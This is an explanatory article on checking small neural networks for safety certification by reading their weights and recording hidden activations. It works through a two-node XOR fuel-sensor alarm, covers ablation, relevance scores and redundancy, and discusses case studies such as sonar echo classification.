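# Checking Small Neural Networks by Inspecting Their Weights and Hidden Activations

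## What inspection of a network means and why certification asks for traceability

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a table of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs come close to the correct answers on a collection of examples. The largest networks have billions of numbers, far too many for anyone to read. Direct inspection means looking at every number, running chosen inputs through the network, recording what each internal computing unit does, and comparing the result with what experts in the field already know. An engineer can do this with a small network, one that has up to a few hundred units. Safety engineers are interested in direct inspection because regulators expect developers of critical software to show how the inside of a program meets its requirements. The question is whether a person who can see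 every number in a small network can check it the way a reviewer checks a page of code.

### The parts of a small network

A feed-forward network takes in a list of numbers, the inputs, and passes signals through one or more layers of hidden nodes to its outputs, with no loop back. A hidden node is a computing unit between input and output. Each connection into it has a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along that connection. The node adds up its weighted inputs and a constant of its own, the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. For hidden node $j$ with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

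$$h_j = f\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to node $j$, $b_j$ is the bias, and $h_j$ is the node's activation, the value it outputs for one input to the network. Small networks mostly use one of two functions for $f$. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any total $z$ to a value between 0 and 1.

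Suppose a node has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. For the input (1, 0.5), the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so a ReLU node outputs 1 and a sigmoid node about 0.73. For the input (0, 1), the total is −1.5, and the outputs are 0 and about 0.18. Because a ReLU node is off when its output is exactly zero, *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) treats it as an if-then-else statement. A sigmoid node never quite reaches zero, so an inspector has to choose a cut-off before calling it "active", and the description depends on that choice.

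A network with 10 inputs, one layer of 20 hidden nodes and one output has 241 weights and biases, which fit on one printed page.

Reading that page is half of direct inspection. For the other half, the engineer runs the network on test patterns, which are inputs chosen in advance, each with a known correct output, and records the activations. The engineer then compares the activations with domain knowledge, which is what experts hold to be true about the task independently of the network. For example, Cheng and colleagues worked with a motion predictor for highway driving. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the state of the road, and its output is a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration. Drivers know that a car should not move left into an occupied lane. An engineer could set the inputs to describe a vehicle on the left,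 run the network, and look for a hidden node that is on in that situation and off when the lane is clear.

Engineers call evidence white-box when it uses the inside of a system and black-box when it uses only inputs and outputs. The same test pattern can give black-box evidence, if the engineer records only the output velocity, or white-box evidence, if the engineer also records the hidden activations. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly make this distinction between methods that analyse each neuron and weight and methods that use only outputs. They hold that output-only methods cannot give a satisfactory argument that a network computes the right function. They also concede that a typical network spreads its function across its weights in a way nobody can follow, which leaves engineers with only the black-box view.

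### What traceability does in ordinary software

Developers of airborne software in the United States and Europe follow a standard called DO-178C. It has five levels, from A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. *Verification of Safety-critical Software* (Andersen and Romanski) sums up much of the aim of the previous version, DO-178B, as "no surprises", meaning that the software does everything in its requirements and nothing else.

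Suppose a car maker writes a lane-change controller by hand. The team starts from a high-level requirement: the car shall not move left while another vehicle occupies the lane to its left. That is too loose to program from. So the team refines it into a low-level requirement, one precise enough for a programmer to write code from it without asking anything further. It might be: if the gap to the nearest vehicle in the left lane is under 10 metres, the leftward velocity is zero. The programmer then writes:

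```c
// REQ_123
float limit_left(float gap, float velocity) {
    if (gap < 10.0) return 0.0;
    return velocity;
}
```

The comment on the first line is the trace. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains that a link from code to requirement is typically just an identifier that an engineer writes by hand above a function. Traceability is the full set of these links, from each requirement to the part of the software that meets it, and back.

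Reviewers trace the links from requirements to code to find any requirement that leads to no code, which suggests that somebody forgot to implement it. They also trace from code back to requirements to find any function that leads to no requirement, which suggests that the program does something nobody asked for. NASA's software handbook gives the same reasons for tracing both ways, as does a passage in DO-178C that LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, quotes. Andersen and Romanski want a safety assessment of any low-level item that has no parent, because it may have introduced an unintended function.

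A trace does not by itself prove that the code is correct. If the programmer had typed `>` instead of `<`, the comment would look the same and the function would let the car move into occupied lanes. Finding the error still takes a person who reads the code, or a test that happens to trigger it. Aravantinos and Diehl treat traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, useful because writing one makes people think about why a piece of code is there. Andersen and Romanski report that in 13 projects totalling 250,000 effective lines of code, engineers using their own judgement found 77 percent of all reported problems, most of them during manual analysis, though I would not rely on the exact figure.

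The data come from Verocel, where both of them worked, and from a study of reverse engineering, which is mainly close reading, so the figure partly reflects how much effort went into reading. Still, careful reading finds a lot in conventional code, which explains why engineers would like to extend inspection to networks.

The links, tests and reviews support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Borg (2019), in *Explainability First! Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks to Argue Safety*, describes complete traceability from safety requirements to implementation and test cases as the backbone of that evidence, and asks what happens when a link ends in a neural network.

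### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, worked through a hypothetical camera system that finds airport signs while an aircraft taxis. Its network is far from small, but the example shows clearly where traceability stops. At system level, the software has to recognise a sign less than 75 metres away. For the network component, they restated this as recognising a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high, which an engineer can check on an image. The input size can also be traced to the requirements, since they chose 128 by 128 pixels to meet them. Training then sets the weights, and no particular weight can be traced to the 75-metre requirement.

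The same thing happens at small scale. If the car maker replaced the hand-written lane-change controller with a network, the running code would come down to two lines:

```
h = relu(W1 * x + b1)
y = W2 * h + b2
```

A reviewer could approve these lines of code in a minute without learning anything about lanes. The code would be the same in a network that advised pilots on cruising altitude. Everything specific to the task is in the numbers `W1`, `b1`, `W2` and `b2`, which training changes without changing the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note the awkward result that a single test case can exercise 100 percent of a network's code.

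Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, call this the traceability issue and assume that nobody can, in practice, map automatically tuned weights to specific functions of the network. The committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning takes a similar view. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast software that humans design for humans with a low-level design that a machine produces and that does not trace directly to functional needs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still lists the mismatch between data-driven development and the aviation standards as a recurring challenge.

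Tracing the weights faces two obstacles, their number and their complexity, and a small network reduces only the first. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that people cannot trace the weights because they cannot understand them, which is largely an argument about the number of weights. They also consider treating the weights as a parameter file, the standard's term for data, such as a configuration table, that alters a program's behaviour without altering its code. Developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical for simple parameter sets of limited size and impossible for large models. A set of 241 numbers is certainly limited in size, but it is much less clear that it is simple. An entry in a configuration table often governs one thing, whereas a change to one outgoing weight of a ReLU node shifts the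 output for every input on which that node is active.

The other obstacle is that even in a small network, nobody wrote the weights to meet a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) places the break in traceability here, because no low-level design leads from the requirements to the weights. This is less damaging than it sounds, because conventional software is sometimes documented after it is written. DO-178B allowed developers to reconstruct missing documents by reverse engineering, and 68 percent of the people surveyed in the study that Andersen and Romanski describe had done some of it. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that a team could write all its traces at the very end, though they advise against it. An inspector who worked out after training which nodes serve which requirement would be doing similar work. The US Federal Aviation Administration worried, however,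 that engineers doing such work might simply restate what the code was doing and never determine what it should be doing. The risk is greater with a network, because there is no programmer's intention to recover.

Aravantinos and Diehl give a further reason why the low-level requirements are missing. If engineers could break a task into parts precise enough to program, they would program it instead of using a network. This argument is persuasive for finding pedestrians in photographs but weaker for small networks that replace a known function, such as the compact network Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, which recommends cruising altitudes in place of a computationally heavy algorithm. Yet even there, the old algorithm specifies only what the outputs should be, not what any hidden node should do.

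Once developers freeze its weights, a feed-forward network always gives the same output for the same input, because it only does ordinary arithmetic. Inspection depends on this, since otherwise the activations recorded in one run might not match those in a later run on the same input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* adds the objection that trained networks are not reliably repeatable, but this is wrong for the networks at issue.

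### Three claims that need separate evidence

An engineer who reports that a small network passed inspection may be claiming any of the following:

1. An inspector can describe what the nodes do.
2. The description is true of the network.
3. A true description shows that the network is safe.

Suppose an inspector runs 50 test patterns through the lane-change network and labels one hidden node "active when a vehicle is on the left". Cheng and colleagues propose replacing links from requirement to code with links of this type, from a node to the condition under which it becomes active, which they call neuron-to-feature traceability. So far, the inspector has shown only that the label fits the 50 patterns tested.

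The label may still be false. The node might also become active on a wet road with no vehicles, or stay at zero for a motorcycle. Even if the node tracks vehicles perfectly, its outgoing weight might be so close to zero that the output hardly depends on it, and the label would then be misleading about the network. More test patterns can expose some of these errors. The inspector can also force the node's activation up or down and see whether the output changes as the label implies it should.

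A network can be dangerous even when its labels are exactly right. Suppose the car's leftward velocity, in metres per second, is $v = 2a - 3b$. Here $b$ is the activation of the vehicle-on-the-left node, which equals 1 when the lane is occupied, and $a$ is the activation of a second node, which rises as the vehicle ahead gets slower. When the lane is occupied and $a = 1$, $v$ is −1 and the car keeps out of the left lane. Behind a stopped lorry, $a$ might reach 2.5, which makes $v = 2$, and the car moves into the occupied lane at two metres per second. Both labels are true and match how sensible people drive, but they leave out the relative sizes of the numbers, which cause the fault. To rule it out, the inspector would need the largest value that $a$ can take while $b$ equals 1, over every possible input, and a list of test patterns does not supply that.

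Cheng and colleagues use neuron-to-feature links to help people understand the implementation. For evidence of correctness, they rely on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. They also check the training data, because the data act as part of the specification and may contain risky driving. Andersen and Romanski similarly argue that in ordinary software somebody has to establish that the requirements describe the right product, and that there are no shortcuts to doing this. An inspector who compares nodes only with the written rules will miss a rule that nobody wrote down. This is a good reason to compare the network with domain knowledge too, since an expert who knows the roads might notice that no node responds to motorcycles.

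## A complete inspection of a two-node network, step by step

A network with two hidden nodes is small enough to inspect completely with pencil and paper. Suppose a fuel tank has two redundant level sensors, each reading from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). An alarm must sound when they disagree, because then at least one is wrong. A network takes the two readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs one number. The alarm sounds if that number is 0.5 or more.

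The team writes four test patterns. The output should be 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 for (0,1) and (1,0). This function is exclusive or (XOR), a standard exercise because a network needs hidden nodes to compute it. Freedman (2019), in *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem*, shows that no weighted sum of the two inputs plus a constant fits all four patterns. The best linear fit gives both inputs zero weight and always outputs 0.5.

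### Two networks that pass the same four tests

Network A has these two hidden nodes and this output:

$$A_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad A_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y_A=A_1-2A_2$$

Network B has these:

$$B_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad B_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y_B=B_1+B_2$$

Both networks come from teaching material. Network A is the XOR example in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reuse in their lecture slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) presents Network B as one of infinitely many solutions and notes that two is the smallest possible number of ReLU nodes.

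The engineer runs all four patterns and writes down every activation:

| Readings | Required output | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $y_A$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $y_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks pass every test. The activations also suggest a simple explanation of network A. $A_1$ is active when at least one sensor is high, and $A_2$ is active only when both are, so the alarm sounds when one sensor is high unless the other is high too. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe the same method in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, where adding a feature that detects when both inputs are on makes XOR solvable. An inspector who stopped here would have a label for each node that agreed with every number in the table.

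### Reading the weights

The incoming weights of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are all 1, so both nodes respond only to the sum of the readings. Network A cannot distinguish (0,1) from (0.5,0.5), since both add up to 1. The incoming weights of $B_1$ are 1 and −1, and those of $B_2$ are −1 and 1, so network B responds to the difference between the readings.

An engineer familiar with fuel tanks knows that they are often half full, and that two working sensors then both read 0.5. None of the four patterns covers this case. For (0.5,0.5), $A_1$ is 1 and $A_2$ is 0, so network A outputs 1 and sounds a false alarm. Network B outputs 0.

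The label "both sensors high" hid the fault. $A_2$ actually becomes active when the readings add up to more than 1, which also happens at (0.2,0.9), where one sensor is low. At half scale the sum is exactly 1, so $A_2$ is still off and subtracts nothing. Writing $s$ for the sum, network A outputs $s$ when $s$ is at most 1 and $s-2(s-1)=2-s$ when it is more. On one line:

$$y_A = 1-|x_1+x_2-1|$$

If both sensors correctly read the same level $x$, the output is $1-|2x-1|$, which is at least 0.5 when $x$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, so the alarm would sound continuously while the tank drained from three-quarters full to one-quarter full.

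Network B takes two lines of algebra. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $B_1 = x_1-x_2$ and $B_2=0$, so the output is $x_1-x_2$. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $B_1=0$ and $B_2=x_2-x_1$, so the output is $x_2-x_1$. In both cases:

$$y_B=|x_1-x_2|$$

This holds for every pair of numbers, including readings outside the range from 0 to 1, which no list of test patterns could have established. The proof still depends on the engineer's decision that absolute difference is the right measure of disagreement. In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman extend XOR to intermediate values differently, counting two inputs as different when they fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Under their rule (0.5, 0.6) counts as different, while network B outputs 0.1, which is more sensible for a fuel gauge.

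*Logical Activation Functions* (2021) criticises the two-node ReLU solution to XOR because it joins two opposite corners of the input square in a stripe, which gives wrong results beyond the training data. Both networks here also join opposite corners. Network A joins the corners where the sensors disagree, and the half-full tank lies in the middle of its stripe. Network B joins the corners where they agree, which is correct for this alarm at any distance from the training data.

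Freedman places the two networks at opposite ends of a continuous family of functions that all pass the four tests. The family extends XOR to values between 0 and 1 by treating them as probabilities. At (0.5,0.5), network B's function gives 0, the middle member $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ gives 0.5, and network A's gives 1, so passing the four tests does not determine the output at half scale. Within the sensor range, network A's output is never lower than network B's, so all of A's mistakes are false alarms. If every pair of readings were equally likely, A would sound the alarm for 75 percent of them and B for 25 percent.

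Training on the four patterns does not determine which function a network learns. Freedman's networks learned some functions from this family and others from outside it. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) also describes training two-node ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights. The training produced six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different functions.

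Trained weights are rarely exactly 1 and −1, but we can often interpret them the same way. Suppose training gave $B_1$ the weights 1.02 and −0.97. When both sensors read $x$, the node would output $0.05x$, which is at most 0.05 and far too small to sound the alarm.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) includes one of the first examples of a network trained by backpropagation, now the usual training method. Its two hidden nodes detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its centre. In each node, the weights on mirror-image inputs are nearly, but not exactly, equal and opposite, for example 7.2 and −7.1. The contributions from the two halves of a symmetrical row therefore cancel almost completely, and a negative bias keeps both nodes off. The sizes of the weights on each side are in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the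 eight possible half-rows gives a different total, which only its mirror image can cancel. The two nodes' weights have opposite signs, so any asymmetrical row turns one of the nodes on. This explanation covers all 64 possible inputs and comes almost entirely from the weights.

### The procedure

The same steps apply to any small network, although the algebra gets harder as nodes are added:

1. Read the signs and sizes of the weights into each node, and its bias. Write down the condition under which the node becomes active, as an inequality where possible. For $A_2$ it is $x_1+x_2>1$.
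2. Run the test patterns and record every activation.
3. Multiply each activation by the node's outgoing weight. The product is the node's contribution to the output for that pattern.
4. Switch the nodes off one at a time and record how the output changes.
5. State the rule that the network appears to follow, precisely enough for someone else to calculate an output from it.
6. Use the rule to predict outputs for new inputs, then run them. Include ordinary operating conditions that the test patterns left out, and inputs close to where each node switches on.

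The third step multiplies each hidden node's activation by its outgoing weight to get the node's contribution to the output. Shultz and Elman trace this method to Sanger's 1989 paper and explain that either number can mislead on its own, since a large weight contributes little when the activation is small, and vice versa. In network A, the contributions for (1,1) are 2 from $A_1$ and −2 from $A_2$, which cancel. For (0.5,0.5) they are 1 and 0, so the engineer can see that the false alarm comes from $A_1$ and that $A_2$ did not offset it.

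Sanger also multiplied each contribution by the sign of the correct answer, so that positive numbers meant the node was helping. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, recommend leaving that sign out because a network doesn't have the correct answer while it runs. Their version suits inspection better, because an engineer can apply it to an input whose correct answer is still in dispute. They tried it on three networks, each with five or six hidden nodes, that had learned Shultz and Elman's version of XOR. The networks had different weights, but the main patterns in their contributions were similar. One pattern separated the two answers, and the other two followed the two inputs.

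For the fourth step, the engineer replaces one activation at a time with zero:

| Node switched off | Output for (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| $A_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $B_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $B_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total error is the sum of the distances between the outputs and the required values. Without $B_1$, the alarm misses the case where the first sensor reads high, and without $B_2$ it misses the opposite case, as expected from the weights. In network A, the alarm never sounds without $A_1$, and without $A_2$ it also sounds when both sensors are high. These results are less helpful because they are also consistent with the false labels, since the removal test uses the same four patterns that produced those labels.

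The fifth and sixth steps expose the problem. The rule "sound when one sensor is high, unless both are" doesn't determine the output for (0.5, 0.5) because it doesn't define "high". To make the rule precise, the inspector has to go back to the weights and replace "high" with a number. The inspector can then test the corrected rules. At (0.7, 0.4), they give 0.9 for network A and 0.3 for network B, which match the networks' actual outputs.

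### Weight diagrams

A table of weights is tiring to read when a network has more than a few nodes, so engineers draw the weights instead. Shultz and Elman credit Hinton with pioneering the weight diagram. In the version that Rumelhart and colleagues printed in 1986, each weight is a rectangle whose area shows its magnitude, white for positive and black for negative. Each node in network A would have two white rectangles for its incoming weights, and each node in network B would have one white and one black, so a reader could quickly see that A adds the sensors and B compares them.

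A diagram by Rumelhart and colleagues shows six hidden nodes from a network that had learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each node has 24 squares, one per person. One node mainly separates the English from the Italians, and another encodes the generation a person belongs to. To make the diagram easier to read, Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each training step, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. Networks trained without this shrinking may contain large weights that have very little effect.

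A diagram of network A without biases would make $A_1$ and $A_2$ look like two copies of one node, because they have identical incoming weights and differ only in their biases. Large outgoing weights can also mislead by overstating a node's importance, for reasons Mozer and Smolensky list in *Skeletonization*. The node's effects may cancel each other in the next layer, or the receiving nodes may already be so close to their maximum that extra input hardly matters. The node's activation may also be nearly constant, in which case a bias could replace it.

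Network size also limits inspection. *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992) shows the weights of a network that recognised handwritten digits with only nine hidden nodes. Each node had 256 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, so the picture contains 2,394 coloured squares. A reader can see light and dark regions in it, but nobody could work out from them what the network does with an unusual 7.

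### Activation tables and clustering

An activation table shows which patterns produce similar activations in a node. Network A has the same activations for (0,1) and (1,0), so it loses the information about which sensor reads high. Network B keeps that information, which a maintenance crew might want. The table doesn't include the outgoing weights or any pattern that nobody ran.

When the table has hundreds of rows, an inspector can use a program to group them. The program treats each row of activations as a point in space, with one dimension per hidden node, and puts nearby points into the same cluster. For network A, the two disagreeing patterns fall on the same point, (1,0), and the two agreeing patterns lie elsewhere, at (0,0) and (2,1), so the network appears to detect disagreement. For network B, the two agreeing patterns fall on (0,0), while the disagreeing ones are at (0,1) and (1,0),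 about 1.41 from each other but only 1 from the agreeing patterns. The clusters therefore make network A, which is faulty, look better than network B, which is correct.

A fifth pattern, (0.5,0.5), reverses that impression. Its activations in network A are (1,0), identical to those of the disagreeing patterns, while its activations in network B are (0,0), which groups it with the agreeing ones. Clustering can therefore help find inputs that a network confuses, provided that the inspector includes them.

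Clustering also misleads in larger networks. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, examined a network with 300 hidden nodes that had learned to pronounce all 2,998 words in its training set correctly. The clusters mostly made sense, with vowels in one group and consonants in another. But the irregular word "give" appeared beside "gibe", and "pint" beside "tint", although the network pronounced all four correctly. An inspector who trusted the clusters would have concluded that the network had learned the rules and missed the exceptions. Cutting the network to 30 hidden nodes did not remove the problem.

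According to Bullinaria, this happens because clustering ignores the outgoing weights. Two points can lie close together and still produce different outputs if the outgoing weights are sensitive to the small difference between them. When Bullinaria weighted the activations by the outgoing weights, the two pronunciations of "i" separated cleanly, with the exceptions near the border. This is guaranteed to work for one hidden layer, because the weighted sum is the output before its final function is applied. Theiss and colleagues recently confirmed the general warning mathematically, showing that networks can have very similar activation patterns while computing different functions, or very different patterns while computing the same one.

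More elaborate searches can find structure that the network does not use. Bullinaria looked for a direction in the 300-dimensional space that separated words with a long "i" from words with a short one, and found perfect separation with 160 examples. Assigning the words to the two groups at random also gave perfect separation. When there are more nodes than examples, some direction will separate almost any grouping, so an inspector should always test a random grouping before trusting the result for a real one.

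### Scoring nodes by removing them

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky turned node removal into a score. The relevance of node $i$ is the extra error that its removal causes:

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

Here $E$ is the network's total error over the training patterns. Since network A makes no errors on its four patterns, the relevance of $A_1$ is 4 and that of $A_2$ is 2, as in the removal table.

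One of their experiments shows why relevance scores can be better than reading weights. They trained a network with a single hidden node on ten patterns in which the first of four inputs always gave the right answer, while the second and third were only partly correlated with it. The relevance of the first input was 5.36, and the other three had almost none. The average weights from the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, so someone reading only the weights might conclude that the second input matters a good deal. The weights from the second and third inputs reflected correlations in the training data, but the network didn't need those inputs to answer correctly.

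Computing the score exactly means rerunning every pattern once for each node. That was expensive in 1988, so Mozer and Smolensky estimated it instead. They multiplied each node's activation by a coefficient $\alpha_i$, equal to 1 in normal operation and 0 when the node is off, and measured how fast the error changed as $\alpha_i$ moved away from 1:

$$\hat\rho_i=-\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i=1}$$

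The estimate fails if $E$ is the usual squared error and the network is nearly perfect. Network A is the extreme case because its outputs equal their targets. The slope of the squared error is zero there, so both nodes get an estimated relevance of zero, even though removing them raises the squared error by 6 and 4. Mozer and Smolensky therefore used the plain distance between output and target for scoring. There is little reason to estimate relevance for a small network today, because 20 nodes and 1,000 patterns require only 20,000 extra runs, which a laptop finishes almost immediately.

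Relevance is a poor guide to safety when the dangerous case is rare. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden nodes on a rule with one exception. The output should be on when the first two of four inputs are on, and also when all four are off. One node learned the rule and the other learned the exception. Over 100 training runs, the rule node's estimated relevance averaged 1.49 and the exception node's averaged 0.17. Removing the exception node leaves a simpler network that is right in 15 of 16 cases, which Mozer and Smolensky present as a possible aid to understanding. But if the sixteenth case were an engine fire, the inspector would most need to check the exception node, despite its low relevance.

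The score also depends on what "off" means. Many researchers replace an activation with its average instead of zero. Holding $A_1$ at its average over the four patterns, which is 1, gives a total error of 2. Holding $A_2$ at its average, 0.25, gives a total error of 3. This method therefore ranks $A_2$ as more important than $A_1$, reversing the ranking we got by setting activations to zero.

Neither choice is obviously right. Setting $A_1$ to zero for the pattern (1,1) leaves $A_2$ at 1, a combination that no input can produce, since $A_1$ is never smaller than $A_2$. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two methods as different doses of the same intervention and finds that some doses push a unit outside its normal range. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons in language models to zero and replacing their activations with values from other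 inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons, so an inspector should at least report which method produced a score, and preferably try both.

### Nodes that back each other up

Removing one node at a time can miss a function that two nodes share. Suppose network B had two copies of $B_1$, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5. For (1,0), removing one copy lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and the alarm still sounds. Removing both silences it. An engineer who removed one copy at a time and recorded only the alarm would conclude that neither copy matters. Recording the output would prevent this mistake, because the drop to 0.5 shows that each copy contributes half of the output.

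In a network with more than one hidden layer, even the output can stay the same. Add to the original network B a node $R$ in a second hidden layer, which receives both sensor readings and the activation of $B_1$, and give it an outgoing weight of 1:

$$R=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-B_1)$$

While $B_1$ works, $R$ is zero for every input. If the engineer switches $B_1$ off, $R$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and exactly replaces $B_1$. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both have a relevance of zero. If the engineer removes both, the alarm never sounds when the first sensor reads high.

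*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that scores taken from an intact network, such as activations, slopes and single removals, can miss dormant backups of this type. It measures the joint effect of two units as

$$I_{\{1,2\}}=\delta_{\{1,2\}}-\delta_1-\delta_2$$

where each $\delta$ is the drop in output caused by a removal. For $B_1$ and $R$ on the pattern (1,0), this is $1-0-0=1$. For $B_1$ and $B_2$ in the original network it is $1-1-0=0$, which means that on this pattern neither compensates for the other. In a network this small, the weights also give $R$ away, since an inspector can see that it receives the same comparison as $B_1$ with $B_1$ itself subtracted.

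Trained networks do contain such redundancy. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised that removing a hidden node often left performance above the required level, even without retraining. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons, associated with the word "an" before a vowel, that still works when any one neuron is removed, including the one that worked best alone.

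The amount of redundancy depends on how many nodes a network has beyond the minimum for its task. In an experiment Bullinaria reports, removing a single contribution could reverse an output for every pattern in networks with the minimum number of hidden nodes, but for no pattern in networks with more than about 150 hidden nodes on the same task. An engineer who wants removal tests to be informative should therefore train the smallest network that can do the task.

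Removing nodes in pairs reveals more backups than removing them one at a time, and it is practical at this scale. A network with 20 hidden nodes has 190 pairs and about a million possible combinations of nodes, and a computer can test them all on a modest set of patterns. With 200 hidden nodes, testing all 19,900 pairs is still manageable, but testing every combination is infeasible. Testing only pairs could miss a function shared by three or more nodes.

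## Case studies comparing hidden nodes with expert knowledge

An engineer can check the fuel-tank alarm against a formula, because it is clear what it means for two sensors to disagree. Most real tasks have no such formula, so the inspector has to compare the hidden nodes with what experts in the field believe, which may be vague, incomplete or wrong. Researchers have tried this on networks that classify sonar echoes, find edges in pictures and recognise stretches of DNA. A match is stronger evidence if the comparison could have revealed a mismatch.

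### Sonar echoes and trained listeners

Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, trained small networks to tell a metal cylinder from a similarly shaped rock by their sonar echoes. The notes for the data set, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, list 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from the rock. The sonar sent out a chirp that rose in pitch, and each echo was converted to 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each representing the energy in one frequency band over a short period. Every network had 60 inputs, up to 24 hidden nodes in one layer, and two outputs, one for each object.

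An echo depends heavily on the angle at which the sound strikes the object. When Gorman and Sejnowski split the data at random, some test sets gave poor results, presumably because they contained angles that were scarce in training. For a second experiment, they grouped similar echoes and divided each group between a training set and a test set of 104 echoes each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over repeated runs:

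| Hidden nodes | Training echoes, balanced split | Test echoes, balanced split | Test echoes, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 73.1 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 96.2 | 85.7 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 98.1 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| 12 | 99.8 | 90.4 | 84.7 |
| 24 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 84.5 |

Each test echo accounts for about one percentage point, so the differences between 6, 12 and 24 nodes mean little. Having any hidden nodes makes a much larger difference. A method that gave each new echo the label of the most similar known echo scored 82.7 percent. Three trained listeners, who each judged 100 echoes, scored between 88 and 97 percent, though they may have used information in the sound that is missing from the 60 numbers.

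Gorman and Sejnowski examined the hidden nodes and found features similar to those that human listeners reported using. The resemblance is encouraging, but they noted it after training, and people describe what they listen for in loose terms that can fit many patterns of weights. A clear mismatch would have been possible only if somebody had written down the listeners' features beforehand, precisely enough to calculate them from an echo.

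The networks did not need these features to classify the echoes. Torres-Moreno and Gordon (2009), in *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task*, found that a single weighted sum of the 60 numbers can separate all the cylinder echoes from all the rock echoes. A network without hidden nodes computes this kind of sum, so it scored only 79.3 percent on the training echoes because training stopped before it found such a sum. The table therefore does not prove that the task needs hidden nodes.

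Separating the training set alone would mean very little, because a weighted sum with 60 inputs and a bias can separate about 96 percent of random labellings of 104 points, provided that the points have no special alignment. Bullinaria found the same problem when random groupings of words separated perfectly. For 208 points the proportion falls to roughly one in a billion, so the separation of the full set reflects real structure in the echoes. An inspector could find human-like features in one trained network and something different in another that scores just as well.

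A project for the US Office of Naval Research used a measurement instead of the listeners' own accounts. Its final report, *Signal Feature Analysis Using Neural Networks & Psychoacoustics* (1993), describes sounds from hollow metal targets that differed in material (brass or steel), wall thickness and angle to the sonar. Navy sonar operators and college students tried to identify all three. The underwater echoes were so hard to identify that listeners did better than chance only on angle. The researchers therefore made a third set of sounds by striking the targets in air with metal, plastic or wood, and asked listeners to name the striker instead of the angle.

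The comparison worked as follows:

1. The researchers counted how often each listener mistook one class of sound for another, such as thin brass at 90 degrees for thin steel at 90 degrees.
2. They used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that places each class at a point in space so that classes the listener often confuses lie close together. Each axis of that space presumably corresponds to some quality that the listener hears.
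3. They trained networks with up to six hidden nodes on the same sounds and recorded each node's activation for every class.
4. They looked for nodes whose activations lined up with the positions of the classes along a listener's axis, then studied the weights of those nodes to see what they responded to.

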